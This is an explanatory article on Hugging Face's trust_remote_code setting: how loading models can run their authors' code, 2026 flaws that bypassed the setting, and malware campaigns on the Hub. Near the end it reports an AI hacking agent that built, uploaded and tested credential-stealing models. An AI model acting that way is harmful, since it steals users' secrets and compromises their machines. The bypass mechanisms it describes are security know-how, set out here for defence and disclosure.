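# Code that runs when loading Hugging Face models and datasets: trust_remote_code and dataset loading scripts

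## How loading a model can run its author's code

Hugging Face runs the Hub, a public website where anyone can upload machine-learning models and datasets. Each upload has its own repository, a versioned folder that holds the data, a configuration file, documentation and sometimes Python files. Loading a model from a repository with Python files can run the author's code on the user's computer. The `trust_remote_code` setting controls whether this happens. Dataset repositories had a similar mechanism, the loading script, until Hugging Face dropped it in 2025.

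The Hugging Face Hub had about 2.1 million models in January 2026, according to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026). Hugging Face's own tool for loading them is transformers, a free Python library that has been downloaded more than 2.2 billion times, according to SecurityBrief UK. Most loads go through one function, `from_pretrained`. The user gives it the name of a repository, and it downloads the model's configuration and weights (the numbers that training produced) and returns a working model.

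### Why the weights are not enough

A model's weights can't be used without instructions for combining them. Hugging Face's *Loading models* describes an architecture as the model's skeleton and a checkpoint as one set of weights for that skeleton. The library first builds the skeleton in memory with random weights, then replaces them with the downloaded ones. Python code defines the skeleton, and the configuration file only supplies settings for it, such as the number of layers and the vocabulary size.

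A model with an established architecture can load without its author's code, because the transformers library already contains the code for that architecture. Siddiq and colleagues explain that early neural networks consisted of standard layers, which a configuration file could describe completely. Newer language models often use non-standard parts, such as a new attention mechanism (the component that relates each word to the others) or a new way to encode word order. A configuration file can't describe a calculation that the library doesn't contain, so the model's developers must either publish Python code with the weights or leave every user to rebuild the architecture.

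Hugging Face added this feature in version 4.11.0 of transformers, released on 27 September 2021 according to its *release notes* (2021). The company called the feature experimental and warned that the library would download code files from the Hub and run them locally. From the start, loading a model this way required the `trust_remote_code` argument. In the same notes, Hugging Face urged users to specify a version when the code came from someone else's repository.

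### One load, step by step

Siddiq and colleagues use DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as their example. The file `configuration_deepseek.py` in its repository defines a Python class named `DeepseekV3Config`. A release of transformers that has no DeepSeek code of its own loads the model as follows.

1. The library downloads the configuration file and reads it. This file is plain data in JSON format, and reading it should run nothing.
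2. The library looks in the configuration for an entry called `auto_map`, which links each standard role to a class in the repository's own Python files. A reference consists of a file name, a dot and a class name, so the one for DeepSeek's configuration class is `configuration_deepseek.DeepseekV3Config`. Authors rarely type these entries. As Hugging Face's *custom_models.md* describes, they register their classes with the library, which writes the mapping when they save the model.
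3. The library checks `trust_remote_code`. For the standard loading classes this comes before any Python file reaches the disk, as CERT Coordination Center's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) confirms in the course of reporting a different part of the library that got the order wrong.
4. If the check passes, the library downloads the Python file and tests whether the outside packages it imports are present. It does not install missing ones; it stops and prints the install command. It then copies the file into a local cache, in a folder that bears the repository's name and the identifier of the exact version. Any other file in the repository that the first one imports follows by the same route.
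5. The library imports the file and takes the class out of it.

The danger comes from importing the file. Python executes a file from top to bottom when it imports it, so every statement outside a function or class definition runs before the library looks for the class it needs. In an example from *Free Hugs*, an article by the security company Checkmarx, the configuration refers to a class that does not exist, so the load fails, but only after the file has run. The same thing happens with the file that defines the model's layers and with the tokenizer, which splits text into units for the model. Checkmarx also shows a case in which the model is sound and the hostile code is loaded with the tokenizer.

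Code loaded this way has the same privileges as any other Python program the user starts. It can read the user's documents and stored credentials, change or delete files, and send data over the network. The library does not run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that would limit its access.

### True, False and unset

Whether transformers runs a model author's code depends on the user's `trust_remote_code` setting and on whether the library has its own code for the architecture. The rules are in Hugging Face's *dynamic_module_utils.py*.

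| `trust_remote_code` | transformers has its own code | Only the repository has the code |
|---|---|---|
| `True` | Check permits repository code | Repository code runs |
| `False` | Built-in code loads | Load stops with an error |
| Not set | Built-in code loads | Library prompts the user |

Hugging Face's *Auto Classes*, the reference page for these functions, lists the default for `trust_remote_code` as `False`, but the source code handles an unset value separately. The library prints a yes-or-no question and waits 15 seconds. Pressing Enter counts as no, and if nobody answers, the load fails with an error. If the operating system lacks the timer the prompt needs, the load fails without asking. The model's code doesn't run by default in any of these cases, although the prompt includes a note that passing `trust_remote_code=True` will avoid the question in future. An unattended program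 has nobody to answer the question, so its developer has to set `trust_remote_code=True` in the script.

Transformers has since added DeepSeek's architecture, and its list of built-in configurations now includes `DeepseekV3Config`. With a current release, a user can leave `trust_remote_code` unset and get the library's version. Someone who copies an older example with `trust_remote_code=True` still gives permission to run the repository's code, because Transformers does not override the setting when built-in code exists.

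`from_pretrained` requires the `trust_remote_code` flag for custom code even when the repository has already been downloaded and is loaded from a local folder, as Hugging Face's *Require trust_remote_code to run a local-directory custom_generate* confirms. "Remote" refers to who supplied the code. The flag must be set to Python's own `False` to deny permission. Checkmarx points out that the text string "False" counts as true in Python, so a program that reads the setting from a text file without converting it will switch the permission on.

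### Unsafe weight files are a separate problem

Remote code is a separate risk from an older one in the weight files themselves, though people often confuse the two. Models built with PyTorch, the framework under most of the library, traditionally stored weights with pickle, Python's general format for saving objects. A pickle file can contain instructions as well as data, and just opening the file may run them. Hugging Face developed safetensors to prevent this. A safetensors file contains only arrays of numbers and labels that describe them, not executable code.

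`from_pretrained` loads safetensors files when the repository has them. Hugging Face's *Security Policy* for the library recommends that users who want to guarantee this also set `use_safetensors`, which makes the load fail if there is no safetensors file.

Using safetensors weights does not stop a repository's Python files from running. A repository can hold harmless safetensors weights beside a Python file that steals passwords, and loading the model with `trust_remote_code=True` will run that file. Setting `trust_remote_code=False` blocks the repository's Python files but does not make a pickle safe to load. A cautious user therefore needs both safetensors weights and `trust_remote_code=False`.

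### What the user agrees to

An older version of Hugging Face's guide presented the `trust_remote_code` argument as a way to make sure that users had read the code and trusted its author, but the library cannot verify either. In practice, setting it to `True` lets whatever Python the configuration refers to, in whatever version the load fetches, run with the user's privileges. The permission applies to the repository name, so it also covers code the user has not read.

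Suppose a user reads every Python file in version A of a repository on Monday, finds nothing wrong, and writes a script that loads the model with `trust_remote_code=True`. On Wednesday the author, or someone who has stolen the author's password, publishes version B. On Thursday the user runs the same script. It does not specify a version, so the library fetches the newest one, finds Python files that are not in its cache, and downloads and runs them, although the user has never seen this code. The library logs a warning that it has downloaded new files and that the user should check them for malicious additions, but in the 2026 version of the source file it still imports them immediately afterward. Siddiq and colleagues include the hijacked maintainer account among their threat scenarios, and note that a good reputation makes users more willing to set the flag.

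The remedy is to pin the revision. `from_pretrained` takes a `revision` argument, which can be a branch, a tag or a commit hash. A commit hash identifies one exact state of the repository. With version A's hash in the script, Thursday's run loads version A, whatever the author or the thief has published since. A branch or tag doesn't guarantee this, because a branch such as `main` moves with every update and an author can reassign a tag. Writing `revision="main"` is arguably worse than omitting the argument, because the code logs its warning about new files only when the user gives no revision.

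Pinning a version keeps the code the same without making it safe. A user who pins a version without reading its code runs the same unknown program each time. Pinning also doesn't control what the code downloads while it runs.

The library can also fetch a model's Python code from a second repository. It does this when an `auto_map` reference begins with that repository's name followed by two hyphens. The user's `revision` applies only to the repository they asked for, and the library uses the newest version of the second one unless the user also sets `code_revision`. So a user can pin a model's repository, read all of it, and still run unpinned code from an account they have never looked at. In the 2025 version of the source file, the library prompted users to inspect the model's repository even when the code was elsewhere. The prompt in the 2026 version identifies the repository that holds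 the code, but a user who has already set `trust_remote_code=True` sees no prompt in either version.

The local cache is another weak point. Siddiq and colleagues describe an attacker who replaces files there while the originals on the Hub stay clean. For a Hub repository, the library copies a Python file into its versioned folder only if the file is not already there, and it does not compare the contents. An attacker needs some access to the machine or its shared storage, so this is a narrower risk than a hijacked account.

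### Who is supposed to read the code

Hugging Face's position has changed little since 2021. It leaves `trust_remote_code` off by default, and its reference page advises users to set it to `True` only for repositories they trust and whose code they have read. In its security policy, the company asks users to always verify the modeling files and recommends pinning a revision. It scans every repository on the Hub for malware but still tells users to take care.

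Few users can review a model's code themselves. Thousands of new models arrive on the Hub each day, and Siddiq and colleagues call manual review of the whole Hub impractical and automated scanning insufficient at that volume. A single user has only one repository to read, but modeling code is specialised, and many people who want to run a model could not write one. Checkmarx adds that habit makes users less cautious, since Apple and Microsoft have both published instructions for their models that tell users to set the flag. A user who follows those instructions is trusting the company's account security as well as its intentions.

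Participants had a version of this argument in *Security considerations for trust_remote_code=True*, a discussion thread for Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generation models. One called the flag a "soft" form of consent, since another library can set it without the user noticing and people copy it from tutorials without knowing what it does. Another replied, as a personal opinion, that adding a specific argument is an explicit choice, that nobody should paste code into production without understanding it, and that the feature also serves people who load only their own code. That is a reasonable defence of the flag as a way to opt in. It is a weaker answer for users who know that code will run but can't judge it, and it doesn't help users whose software sets the flag for them.

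Moving a model's architecture into the transformers library spares most users the decision. When Calvinnncy97 asked on a model's discussion page, *Is there no way I can use trust_remote_code=False?*, the answer was to open a pull request, a proposal to add the model's code to the library. The library's maintainers then review the code once, and everyone else can load the model with remote code switched off. DeepSeek's architecture can now be loaded this way. The work takes time and needs a volunteer, so the newest architectures, which people are often keenest to try, tend to be the ones that still require `trust_remote_code=True`.

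## When refusing remote code did not stop it

Setting `trust_remote_code=False` is supposed to keep a repository's Python code from running. In 2026 researchers disclosed six flaws in transformers and the image-generation library Diffusers that bypassed or weakened this protection. Each has a CVE number, the public identifier for a known software vulnerability. Hugging Face has fixed all six.

| CVE | Library | Fault | Affected versions | Fixed in |
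|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026-4372 | transformers | A configuration field led to a code loader that had no consent check | 4.56.0 to 5.2.x | 5.3.0 |
| 2026-5241 | transformers | The repository's configuration replaced the user's refusal | 4.53.0 until the fix | 5.5.0 |
| 2026-44513 | Diffusers | The check looked at the wrong repository or never ran | All before the fix | 0.38.0 |
| 2026-44827 | Diffusers | The loader found custom code that the check had missed | All before the fix | 0.38.0 |
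| 2026-45804 | Diffusers | The repository could change between check and load | All before the fix | 0.38.0 |
| 2026-80047 | transformers | A Python file reached the disk before the check | 4.57.0 to 5.16.1 | 5.17.0 |

### A configuration field that fetched code

The security company Pluto Security found CVE-2026-4372 by tracing what transformers does with each value in a downloaded configuration file. One value selects the program that calculates attention. Since version 4.50.0, released in March 2025, transformers has been able to download faster versions of that program from the Hub. These versions, called kernels, are small routines tuned for particular hardware. They are distributed as Python packages, so importing one runs its code.

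Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* describes three weaknesses that combined into one flaw.

1. Transformers copied every field of the configuration file into its own configuration object, with no list of permitted names. It even copied names that begin with an underscore, which Python programmers use for private, internal values.
2. One of these private fields, `_attn_implementation_internal`, selected the attention program. Hugging Face's developers had partly foreseen the danger. When transformers read a file, it replaced the public version of this field with the caller's own choice, and when it saved a file, it removed the private version. It did not remove the private version when reading.
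3. The kernel loader took any value of the form "owner/name" to be a repository on the Hub. It downloaded the package from that repository and imported it without consulting `trust_remote_code`.

An attacker could therefore publish an ordinary-looking model with one extra line in its configuration that pointed to hostile code in a second repository. The user received a working model and saw no prompt or warning.

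The attack worked only if the user had also installed `kernels`, an optional package. The vulnerable code path first appeared in transformers 4.56.0 on 29 August 2025, in a change meant to tidy up kernel loading. Every release contained it until 5.3.0 came out on 4 March 2026, 187 days later.

Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions in that period, a figure that SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) repeated. This greatly overstates how many machines were exposed. The `kernels` package was downloaded about 1.7 million times in the same period, less than 1% as often. Automated systems download the same package repeatedly, so neither figure is a count of machines, and some copies of `kernels` will have gone to machines with a safe version of transformers.

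Pluto Security argues that the `kernels` requirement concentrated the risk instead of reducing it. The package comes with the popular `transformers[all]` install option. According to the company, it also comes with every setup that runs models on graphics processors, and such machines often hold cloud credentials. They are plausibly attractive targets, but 1.7 million downloads seems too few for the package to be in every such setup. Weekly downloads of `kernels` did rise from about 30,000 to 270,000 over the period, so the exposure was growing. Pluto Security reports no case of an attacker using the flaw.

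### Blocking fields or approving them

Hugging Face fixed this with two changes. Transformers no longer copies the private fields `_attn_implementation_internal` and `_experts_implementation_internal` from a configuration file. The kernel loader now requires `trust_remote_code=True` for any kernel from outside `kernels-community`, Hugging Face's own collection.

The first part is a blocklist, so transformers accepts every field except the two listed. Pluto Security would prefer an allowlist, which would accept only approved fields. A blocklist protects users only if developers think of every dangerous field, including any added later. An allowlist would be safer but more work to maintain, since each architecture has its own settings and custom models add more.

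The second part of the fix makes this choice less important for kernels, because even if an attacker found another field that reached the kernel loader, the load would still fail without the user's consent. The blocklist is still a weakness if another private field turns out to control something else dangerous.

### A quick fix and a late warning

Pluto Security reported the flaw on 23 February 2026 through huntr, a platform that handles vulnerability reports for AI software. An automated system there closed the report as a duplicate of an unrelated one from 2024, so Pluto Security also contacted Hugging Face through GitHub. Hugging Face published the fixed release within 10 days of the first report.

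Users had little way of knowing that they needed the fix. The release notes mentioned "a security vulnerability" in one item about kernels, with no severity rating and no hint that `trust_remote_code=False` had failed. The CVE came out on 24 May, 81 days after the fix. Until then, an attacker could have worked out the flaw from the corrected code, which was public. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly transformers downloads.

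The two companies also disagreed about severity. Pluto Security submitted a score of 9.6 out of 10 (critical), and Hugging Face reduced it to 7.8 (high). The score breakdown in OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, classes the attack as local, although the hostile model is downloaded from the internet. The advisory for CVE-2026-44513 in Diffusers classes the attack as coming over the network and has the same values in every other category, and that one difference raises its score by a full point, to 8.8.

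OSV also lists every version of transformers before 5.3.0 as affected, and it does not mention that the attack needs the `kernels` package. Pluto Security's narrower range is more convincing, because the company identifies the change that created the vulnerable code path. A scanner that relies on the public record will wrongly report this flaw in older versions.

### A configuration that overrode the user

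CVE-2026-5241 was a more direct failure, because the repository could override the user's refusal to run remote code. It affected LightGlue, a model that matches points between two images. LightGlue needs a second model, a detector, to find the points, so loading LightGlue's configuration can also load the detector's configuration from another repository.

MITRE's *Policy Bypass in LightGlue Nested Config Resolution in huggingface/transformers* (2026) explains that the LightGlue code took the `trust_remote_code` value for this nested load from the downloaded configuration file. If the file contained `true`, transformers ran the detector's Python code even when the user had passed `False`. This attack did not depend on the `kernels` package.

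The setting seems to have had an innocent purpose. It let LightGlue work with detectors that transformers did not include, according to ZeroPath's *Quick Look* (2026), an analysis that its publisher labels as entirely AI-generated. The analysis also reports that Hugging Face's fix added an automated rule against using `trust_remote_code` in the library's built-in model code. An allowlist of configuration fields might not have prevented this flaw, because `trust_remote_code` was an official LightGlue setting and could well have been on the list.

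Public databases list different versions as vulnerable. MITRE lists everything before 5.5.0, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-5241* adds that LightGlue first appeared in 4.53.0. But OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) lists only 5.2.0, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2290* (2026), which comes from the Python community's advisory database, gives 5.2.0 as the last affected version. Anyone who upgraded to 5.3.0 in March to fix the kernel flaw was still exposed to the LightGlue flaw, and a scanner using either OSV entry would not have flagged it.

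### A check in the wrong place

Gal Zaban and Ido Shani of the security company Zafran published the Diffusers flaws under the name FaceHugger in July 2026. An image-generation model usually has several parts, and Diffusers joins them in a pipeline. A repository can supply its own Python code for the pipeline, and loading that code requires `trust_remote_code=True`.

*FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) explains that Diffusers split loading into two stages. A download function fetched the configuration, decided whether the repository had custom code, and stopped if the user had not allowed it. A later stage examined the files again, decided independently which code to import, and imported it without another check. An attacker only had to make the second stage find code that the first had missed. Researchers found several ways to do this.

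- **The code came from a different repository.** A user can load a model from one repository with pipeline code from another. The check searched the first repository's list of files, while the loader ran code from the second.
- **The model was already on disk.** When the user loaded a local folder, Diffusers skipped the download function and the check inside it. Custom code in the folder ran, and so did pipeline code that the user requested from the Hub.
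- **An empty value became a file name.** If the user did not ask for a custom pipeline, Python stored the missing name as `None`. The check correctly read this as "no custom pipeline", but the loader inserted it into a file name and looked for `None.py`. A repository with a file of that name could run code during an entirely ordinary load.
- **The repository changed during the load.** Diffusers fetched the configuration and the remaining files in separate requests, and each request took the newest version. An attacker could swap the configuration between the two.

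The first two cases share CVE-2026-44513, which the GitHub user Vancir reported. Zaban and Shani found the others, CVE-2026-44827 and CVE-2026-45804. CVE-2026-45804 is the hardest to exploit. In their tests, the gap between the two requests lasted about 0.3 seconds, and the attack failed if the user already had all the files. An attacker could not realistically target one person this way, but could switch a popular repository back and forth between versions and catch a small share of its downloads. Pinning a commit hash prevents the attack because both requests then fetch the same version.

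Zaban and Shani describe all of these as "time-of-check to time-of-use" flaws, in which something changes after a program has checked it. That fits the last case well but the others less so. With a local folder, there was no check at all. According to the `None.py` advisory, which GCVE reproduces, that flaw also has a separate cause, a mistake in building a file name. All of these flaws are better described as having the check in the download function instead of at the point where Diffusers loads code, which is the description in OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026), the advisory for the first two cases.

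Hugging Face moved the permission check into the function that loads custom Python code in version 0.38.0, released about six weeks after Zafran's report. Every load of custom code now passes through that function, which refuses if the user has not given permission. This fixed all the cases where code ran despite a refusal.

Transformers had a similar flaw in how it handled local folders. A repository can include its own Python code for generating text, which the user selects with an argument called `custom_generate`. Until June 2026, transformers ran this code from a local folder without asking permission, because it treated anything on the user's disk as trusted. By contrast, `from_pretrained` already required permission for local model code. Hugging Face fixed the flaw by treating the code as remote wherever it is stored.

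Zaban and Shani also reported a timing flaw in transformers that affects users who have set `trust_remote_code=True`. If a repository's owner publishes an update after the library reads the configuration but before it fetches the code, the library can combine the old configuration with the new code. It runs the new code after only the usual warning about new files. Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged the problem, but Zaban and Shani do not name a release that fixes it.

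### A file saved before the check

CVE-2026-80047 also involves `custom_generate`, but here refusing did prevent the code from running. Transformers downloaded the repository's text-generation file to the local cache before checking for permission, so the file stayed on the disk even if the user refused.

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published its first note on 1 September 2026 without a fix or a statement from Hugging Face. Hugging Face released the fix in version 5.17.0 on 9 September. CERT/CC's updated note includes a detailed reply from the company, which confirms the flaw but disputes its severity.

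Hugging Face's first objection is that the severity score is too high. OSV's *CVE-2026-80047* (2026) still gives 7.8, based on complete loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Hugging Face points out that this rating describes an attack that runs code, while the advisory states that the permission check blocked execution. The company's own score is 4.3, or low.

Hugging Face also rejects CERT/CC's warning that a later, trusted load might run the leftover file. For repositories on the Hub, the cache path includes the exact commit hash, so the file could not replace code from another repository or version. Hugging Face invited the reporter to send a demonstration if he had one.

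Hugging Face's position is stronger in both arguments. If a user later allowed code from the same version of the same repository, the library would run that file whether or not an earlier load had saved it. Saving the file is still a fault, because someone who refuses a repository's code does not expect to find it on their disk. In versions 4.57.0 to 4.57.6, an ordinary `from_pretrained` call saved the file. From 5.0.0, the library saved it only if the user explicitly requested custom generation.

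### Programs that consent for their users

Refusing remote code also has no effect if the program loading the model doesn't pass the refusal on. LMDeploy, a toolkit for running language models on servers, hard-coded `trust_remote_code=True` in several of its calls to transformers. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-46432* (2026), which reproduces the LMDeploy advisory GHSA-m549-qq94-fvhg, anyone who could change which model a server loaded could point it to a hostile repository, and LMDeploy would run that repository's code with the server's privileges.

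Transformers worked correctly here, because it was given permission to run the code, but the people running the server had not given that permission and had no way to withhold it. In a second advisory on the same fault, reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2026-46517* (2026), the reporter wrote that someone who mistypes a repository's name or follows a bad tutorial can run a stranger's code without ever agreeing to it. He did not consider this an attack over the network, because the user chooses the model. Comparable programs such as vLLM leave `trust_remote_code` off unless the user turns it on.

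LMDeploy 0.13.0 fixed the vulnerability in the first advisory. GitLab's page for the second still lists no solution, but OSV's *CVE-2026-46517* (2026) lists 0.13.0 as the fix.

### Is the flag a reliable boundary?

One view is that these were ordinary bugs. Each had a specific cause, and Hugging Face fixed each one, in the kernel case within days. None of the disclosures identifies a victim. Some of the fixes also prevent related mistakes. Diffusers now checks all custom Python code in one place, and the reported rule in transformers covers every built-in model, not only LightGlue. Large programs have security flaws, and people do not usually abandon a safeguard because it needed patching.

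The other view is that a consent check will keep failing when many separate parts of a library can load code. The history of transformers supports this. The `trust_remote_code` setting dates from 2021, and downloadable kernels, LightGlue and custom text generation were added in 2025. Each addition gave the library a new way to load Python code, and each time the developers left a gap in the check. Reorganising old code was also risky. According to Hugging Face, transformers versions 4.52 to 4.56.2 asked for consent before downloading text-generation code, but version 4.57.0 downloaded the code before asking.

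A single check, as in Diffusers, reduces this danger but covers only the code that passes through it, and the kernel loader in transformers imported its packages by a separate route. Pluto Security also points to a similar failure in PyTorch, whose `weights_only=True` setting is meant to make weight files safe to open. In April 2025, researchers disclosed a way for a crafted file to run code despite that setting. Pluto Security concludes that users should treat loading any model as running code, whatever the settings, and do it on an isolated machine without valuable credentials.

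Hugging Face warns in its security policy that downloading other people's files from any platform carries risk. But Yotam Perkal of Pluto Security told SiliconANGLE that many organisations had spent years building policies on the idea that loading a model is safe with `trust_remote_code` off.

The second view is the better guide for anyone who loads strangers' models on a machine that holds something valuable. Setting the flag to `False` is still worthwhile because it blocks the simplest attack, a hostile Python file named in the model's configuration, which works without any flaw in the library. But keeping the flag set to `False` and updating promptly would not have protected a user with the `kernels` package installed between August 2025 and March 2026, when every new release of transformers had the same vulnerability.

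## How common custom model code is, and how it has been abused

About one in 57 model repositories on Hugging Face contains custom Python code for loading the model, according to Siddiq and colleagues. Almost none of this code seems to be malicious, though much of it is carelessly written. But in autumn 2026 security companies reported two campaigns that used `trust_remote_code` to attack users. One mined cryptocurrency on other people's servers, and the other was built to steal credentials.

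### Counting the repositories

Siddiq and colleagues began with an existing list of 15 popular model-sharing sites and kept five: Hugging Face, ModelScope, OpenCSG, OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub. Each had to be public, let researchers list its repositories, and let a standard library load a model together with its code. On four of these, they counted a repository if it had the tag `custom_code` or contained a Python file with a typical name, such as `tokenizer.py`, `__init__.py` or anything beginning with `modeling_`. They included everything on OpenMMLab, which has its own loading library.

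On Hugging Face, 36,697 of 2,107,935 repositories (1.74%) met these criteria. The share was 3.20% on OpenCSG and 4.65% on ModelScope. The other two sites had only 42 repositories between them, all of which met the criteria.

Users created fewer than 100 such repositories a month on Hugging Face in late 2022, and 4,898 in April 2025. Siddiq and colleagues link the peaks to major releases such as DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 and Qwen3, after which thousands of people published their own variants. The only evidence they give for this link is that the timing matches.

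The 1.74% figure probably overstates how many repositories need custom code. Transformers runs only the files that `auto_map` leads to, so a repository can contain an `__init__.py` left over from training that the library never opens. DeepSeek-R1 also meets the criteria because its Python files are still there, although current versions of transformers can load it without them. The criteria could also miss repositories whose configuration file points to code in another repository. Such a repository may have no Python files of its own, and it would then count only if it had the tag.

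The figure is also a poor measure of how often people run custom code, because it counts a rarely downloaded experiment the same as a model that thousands of companies use. Popular new architectures often need custom code, so the share of loads that run it could be well above 1.74%. That share could also fall quickly when the library adds support for a popular model.

The Hub has grown since the study. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports 3,273,389 public model repositories in November 2026. If the share with custom code has stayed the same, about 57,000 repositories now contain it.

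### Careless code and malicious code

Siddiq and colleagues next looked for security problems using static analysis, which examines code without running it. The repositories from all five sites contained 128,487 Python files, many of them training scripts or leftovers. To find the files that could run during loading, they started with those that usually begin the process and traced which functions and files those could call. This left 67,009 files. Python programs can choose what to import while running, so the method may have missed some.

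Three of the tools they used look for weak or dangerous coding patterns. The fourth, YARA, compares files with signatures of known malware and other file types. On Hugging Face they produced these results:

| Tool | Repositories flagged | Most common finding |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 2,824 (7.70%) | `assert` statements (78% of findings) |
| Semgrep | 1,691 (4.60%) | NumPy, a numerical library, used inside PyTorch code (42%) |
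| CodeQL | 1,894 (5.16%) | Comparisons that might reveal a secret through their timing (98%) |
| YARA | 2,562 (6.98%) | Signature of a 3D file format (83%) |

Most of these findings are not signs of danger. An `assert` statement stops a program when a condition is false, and programmers use it to catch their own mistakes. Bandit flags it because Python skips these statements in its optimised mode. Bandit's second most common category was hard-coded passwords, with about 10,000 findings. Many of these are probably false alarms, because Bandit identifies likely passwords by variable name, and "token" is one of the words it matches. Language-model code often uses that word in variable names because a token is also a unit of text. The two meanings of "token" may also explain some of CodeQL's timing warnings.

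More importantly, Semgrep found 1,557 uses of pickle with PyTorch and 494 uses of `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code, and Bandit flagged 3,803 downloads from the Hub as unsafe. These patterns can let a third party attack users through code whose author meant no harm. For example, a user may choose a model with safetensors weights to avoid pickle, but the model's own Python code can still open a pickle file.

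None of this shows that a repository is malicious. Siddiq and colleagues say in their results section that matches for virtual machine detection, which malware uses to hide from analysts, do not confirm malicious behaviour. In their conclusion, however, they describe most of the malicious code they found as attempts to detect virtual machines. The more cautious reading in the results section is better, because the signatures for two virtual machine programs, VirtualBox and QEMU, each matched exactly 1,260 times, which suggests that the same pieces of text set off both.

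### What developers think the flag does

Siddiq and colleagues also read 612 discussions about `trust_remote_code` and PyTorch Hub's equivalent, `trust_repo`. Most were pull requests and issue reports on GitHub, and the rest came from GitHub discussions, Hugging Face's forum and Stack Overflow.

The most serious misunderstanding was that `trust_remote_code` only lets the library read a model's metadata, such as its settings. Someone who believes this has no reason to inspect the Python files or isolate the program. Other developers confused the flag with revision pinning and thought that setting one made the other unnecessary. Some expected the flag to work the same way for every model and framework.

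The discussions don't show how common these beliefs are, because people usually post when something has gone wrong, and the researchers kept GitHub issues and pull requests only if the title contained a flag's name. The researchers also found it hard to decide which posts were relevant. Two of them, judging separately, agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

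Many posts were about practical problems. Some programs did not pass the flag on to the library, so models failed to load even though the user had given permission. Some hosting services and model leaderboards did not allow remote code. Developers who wanted to avoid the flag sometimes copied a model's files by hand or changed the library to bypass the check. Copying the code does not make it safer, because the same code then runs without any check.

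### Fake Qwen2 models that mined cryptocurrency

In October 2026 Pluto Security reported 31 malicious repositories on Hugging Face, published from seven accounts. Most were presented as small test versions of Alibaba's language model Qwen2. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the findings, confirms that the attack used `trust_remote_code`. If the user had allowed remote code, the malware ran before any model loaded, without needing a flaw in the library.

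The most popular repository, `MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny`, contained no model. Its script installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as a Linux system process, restarted it whenever it stopped, and removed rival miners. Some versions also opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker run commands on the victim's machine. The attacker targeted servers with graphics processors, which are useful for both mining and AI.

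Pluto Security found the first group of repositories through backup files that the attacker had left in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the linked accounts after complaints, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. A later version included a script that could break out of a container, which isolates programs, and take over the server running it.

By 28 October `qwen2-tiny` had 28,412 downloads, though Pluto Security warns that this is not the number of infected servers. Better evidence of real victims comes from nine machines, apparently in one cluster, that the researchers saw start mining at the same moment. The machines stopped about six minutes later, possibly because an administrator stepped in. The researchers estimate that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000. That is a small return, but the attack was cheap, and the attacker could have done much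 more damage with a reverse shell than with a miner.

### An AI agent that published credential stealers

On 24 November 2026 the security company JFrog reported malicious models that it believes an AI agent built, uploaded and tested. The agent, ARTEX, is an offensive hacking tool and was running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. JFrog has not identified the person directing it. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's report.

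The first model, `llama-3.2-1b-tuned`, contained three attempts to run malicious code. Its configuration used `auto_map` to point to malicious Python files, two weight files contained malicious pickles, and its chat template (the text pattern that formats a conversation for the model) contained code meant to run commands. PyTorch 2.6 and later block the pickles by default, and transformers blocks the template's commands by rendering chat templates in a restricted environment. Nothing similar blocks the `auto_map` files once the user has set `trust_remote_code=True`.

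The program collected environment variables, where servers often store passwords and keys. It also collected access tokens for Kubernetes, a system that manages containers, and uploaded both to the attacker's Hugging Face repository. Fourteen seconds after the first model went online, the agent tested it on its own machine and published its own OpenAI key and database password.

Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a second model. It had no weights, so pickle scanners had nothing to examine, and Hugging Face showed no warning. The company disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. JFrog found no stolen data from real victims.

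### Attacks that did not need the flag

Other malware on the Hub did not use `trust_remote_code`. In May 2026 a repository called `Open-OSS/privacy-filter` copied the name and description of a genuine OpenAI release. It appeared among the site's top trending repositories and showed more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it. Its `loader.py` file downloaded and ran a password-stealing program on Windows. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) warns people who had downloaded the repository and run one of its files, such as `start.bat` or `loader.py`. Setting `trust_remote_code=False` would not have protected them, because they ran the file directly instead of through transformers.

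An earlier fake Qwen2 model is easy to confuse with Pluto Security's case. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a March 2026 repository whose only payload was a small pickle file. The repository was downloaded 108 times in three days. Düzgün found another group of five malicious models, downloaded 2,428 times in total. The main campaign hid a Windows trojan at the end of GGUF files, which are used to run language models on personal computers.

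It is hard to tell from these cases how much of the malware on Hugging Face uses custom model code, because researchers find what their tools look for. Download counts don't show how many people ran the code. The known remote-code attacks involve dozens of repositories out of tens of thousands with custom code, so a randomly chosen one is very unlikely to be malicious. But attackers copy well-known names to get people to choose their repositories.

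### Scanning uploads

Hugging Face scans every upload with the antivirus program ClamAV, a pickle scanner, a tool that looks for leaked passwords, and services from Protect AI and JFrog. None of the other four sites had documented automated scanning when Siddiq and colleagues checked in October 2025. Scanning is free for users and catches known malware, including in files they would never open.

Scanning is much weaker against custom Python code. Siddiq and colleagues ran ClamAV and three scanners made for AI models (PickleScan, ModelScan and ModelAudit) on their collection and found nothing in the code that could run during loading. These tools mainly examine saved model files such as pickles, so this result doesn't show that the code was clean. The Protect AI and JFrog scanners on the Hub also missed the fake Qwen2 models. According to Antipov, these scanners looked for known malware and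 dangerous file formats and did not detect what the Python code was doing.

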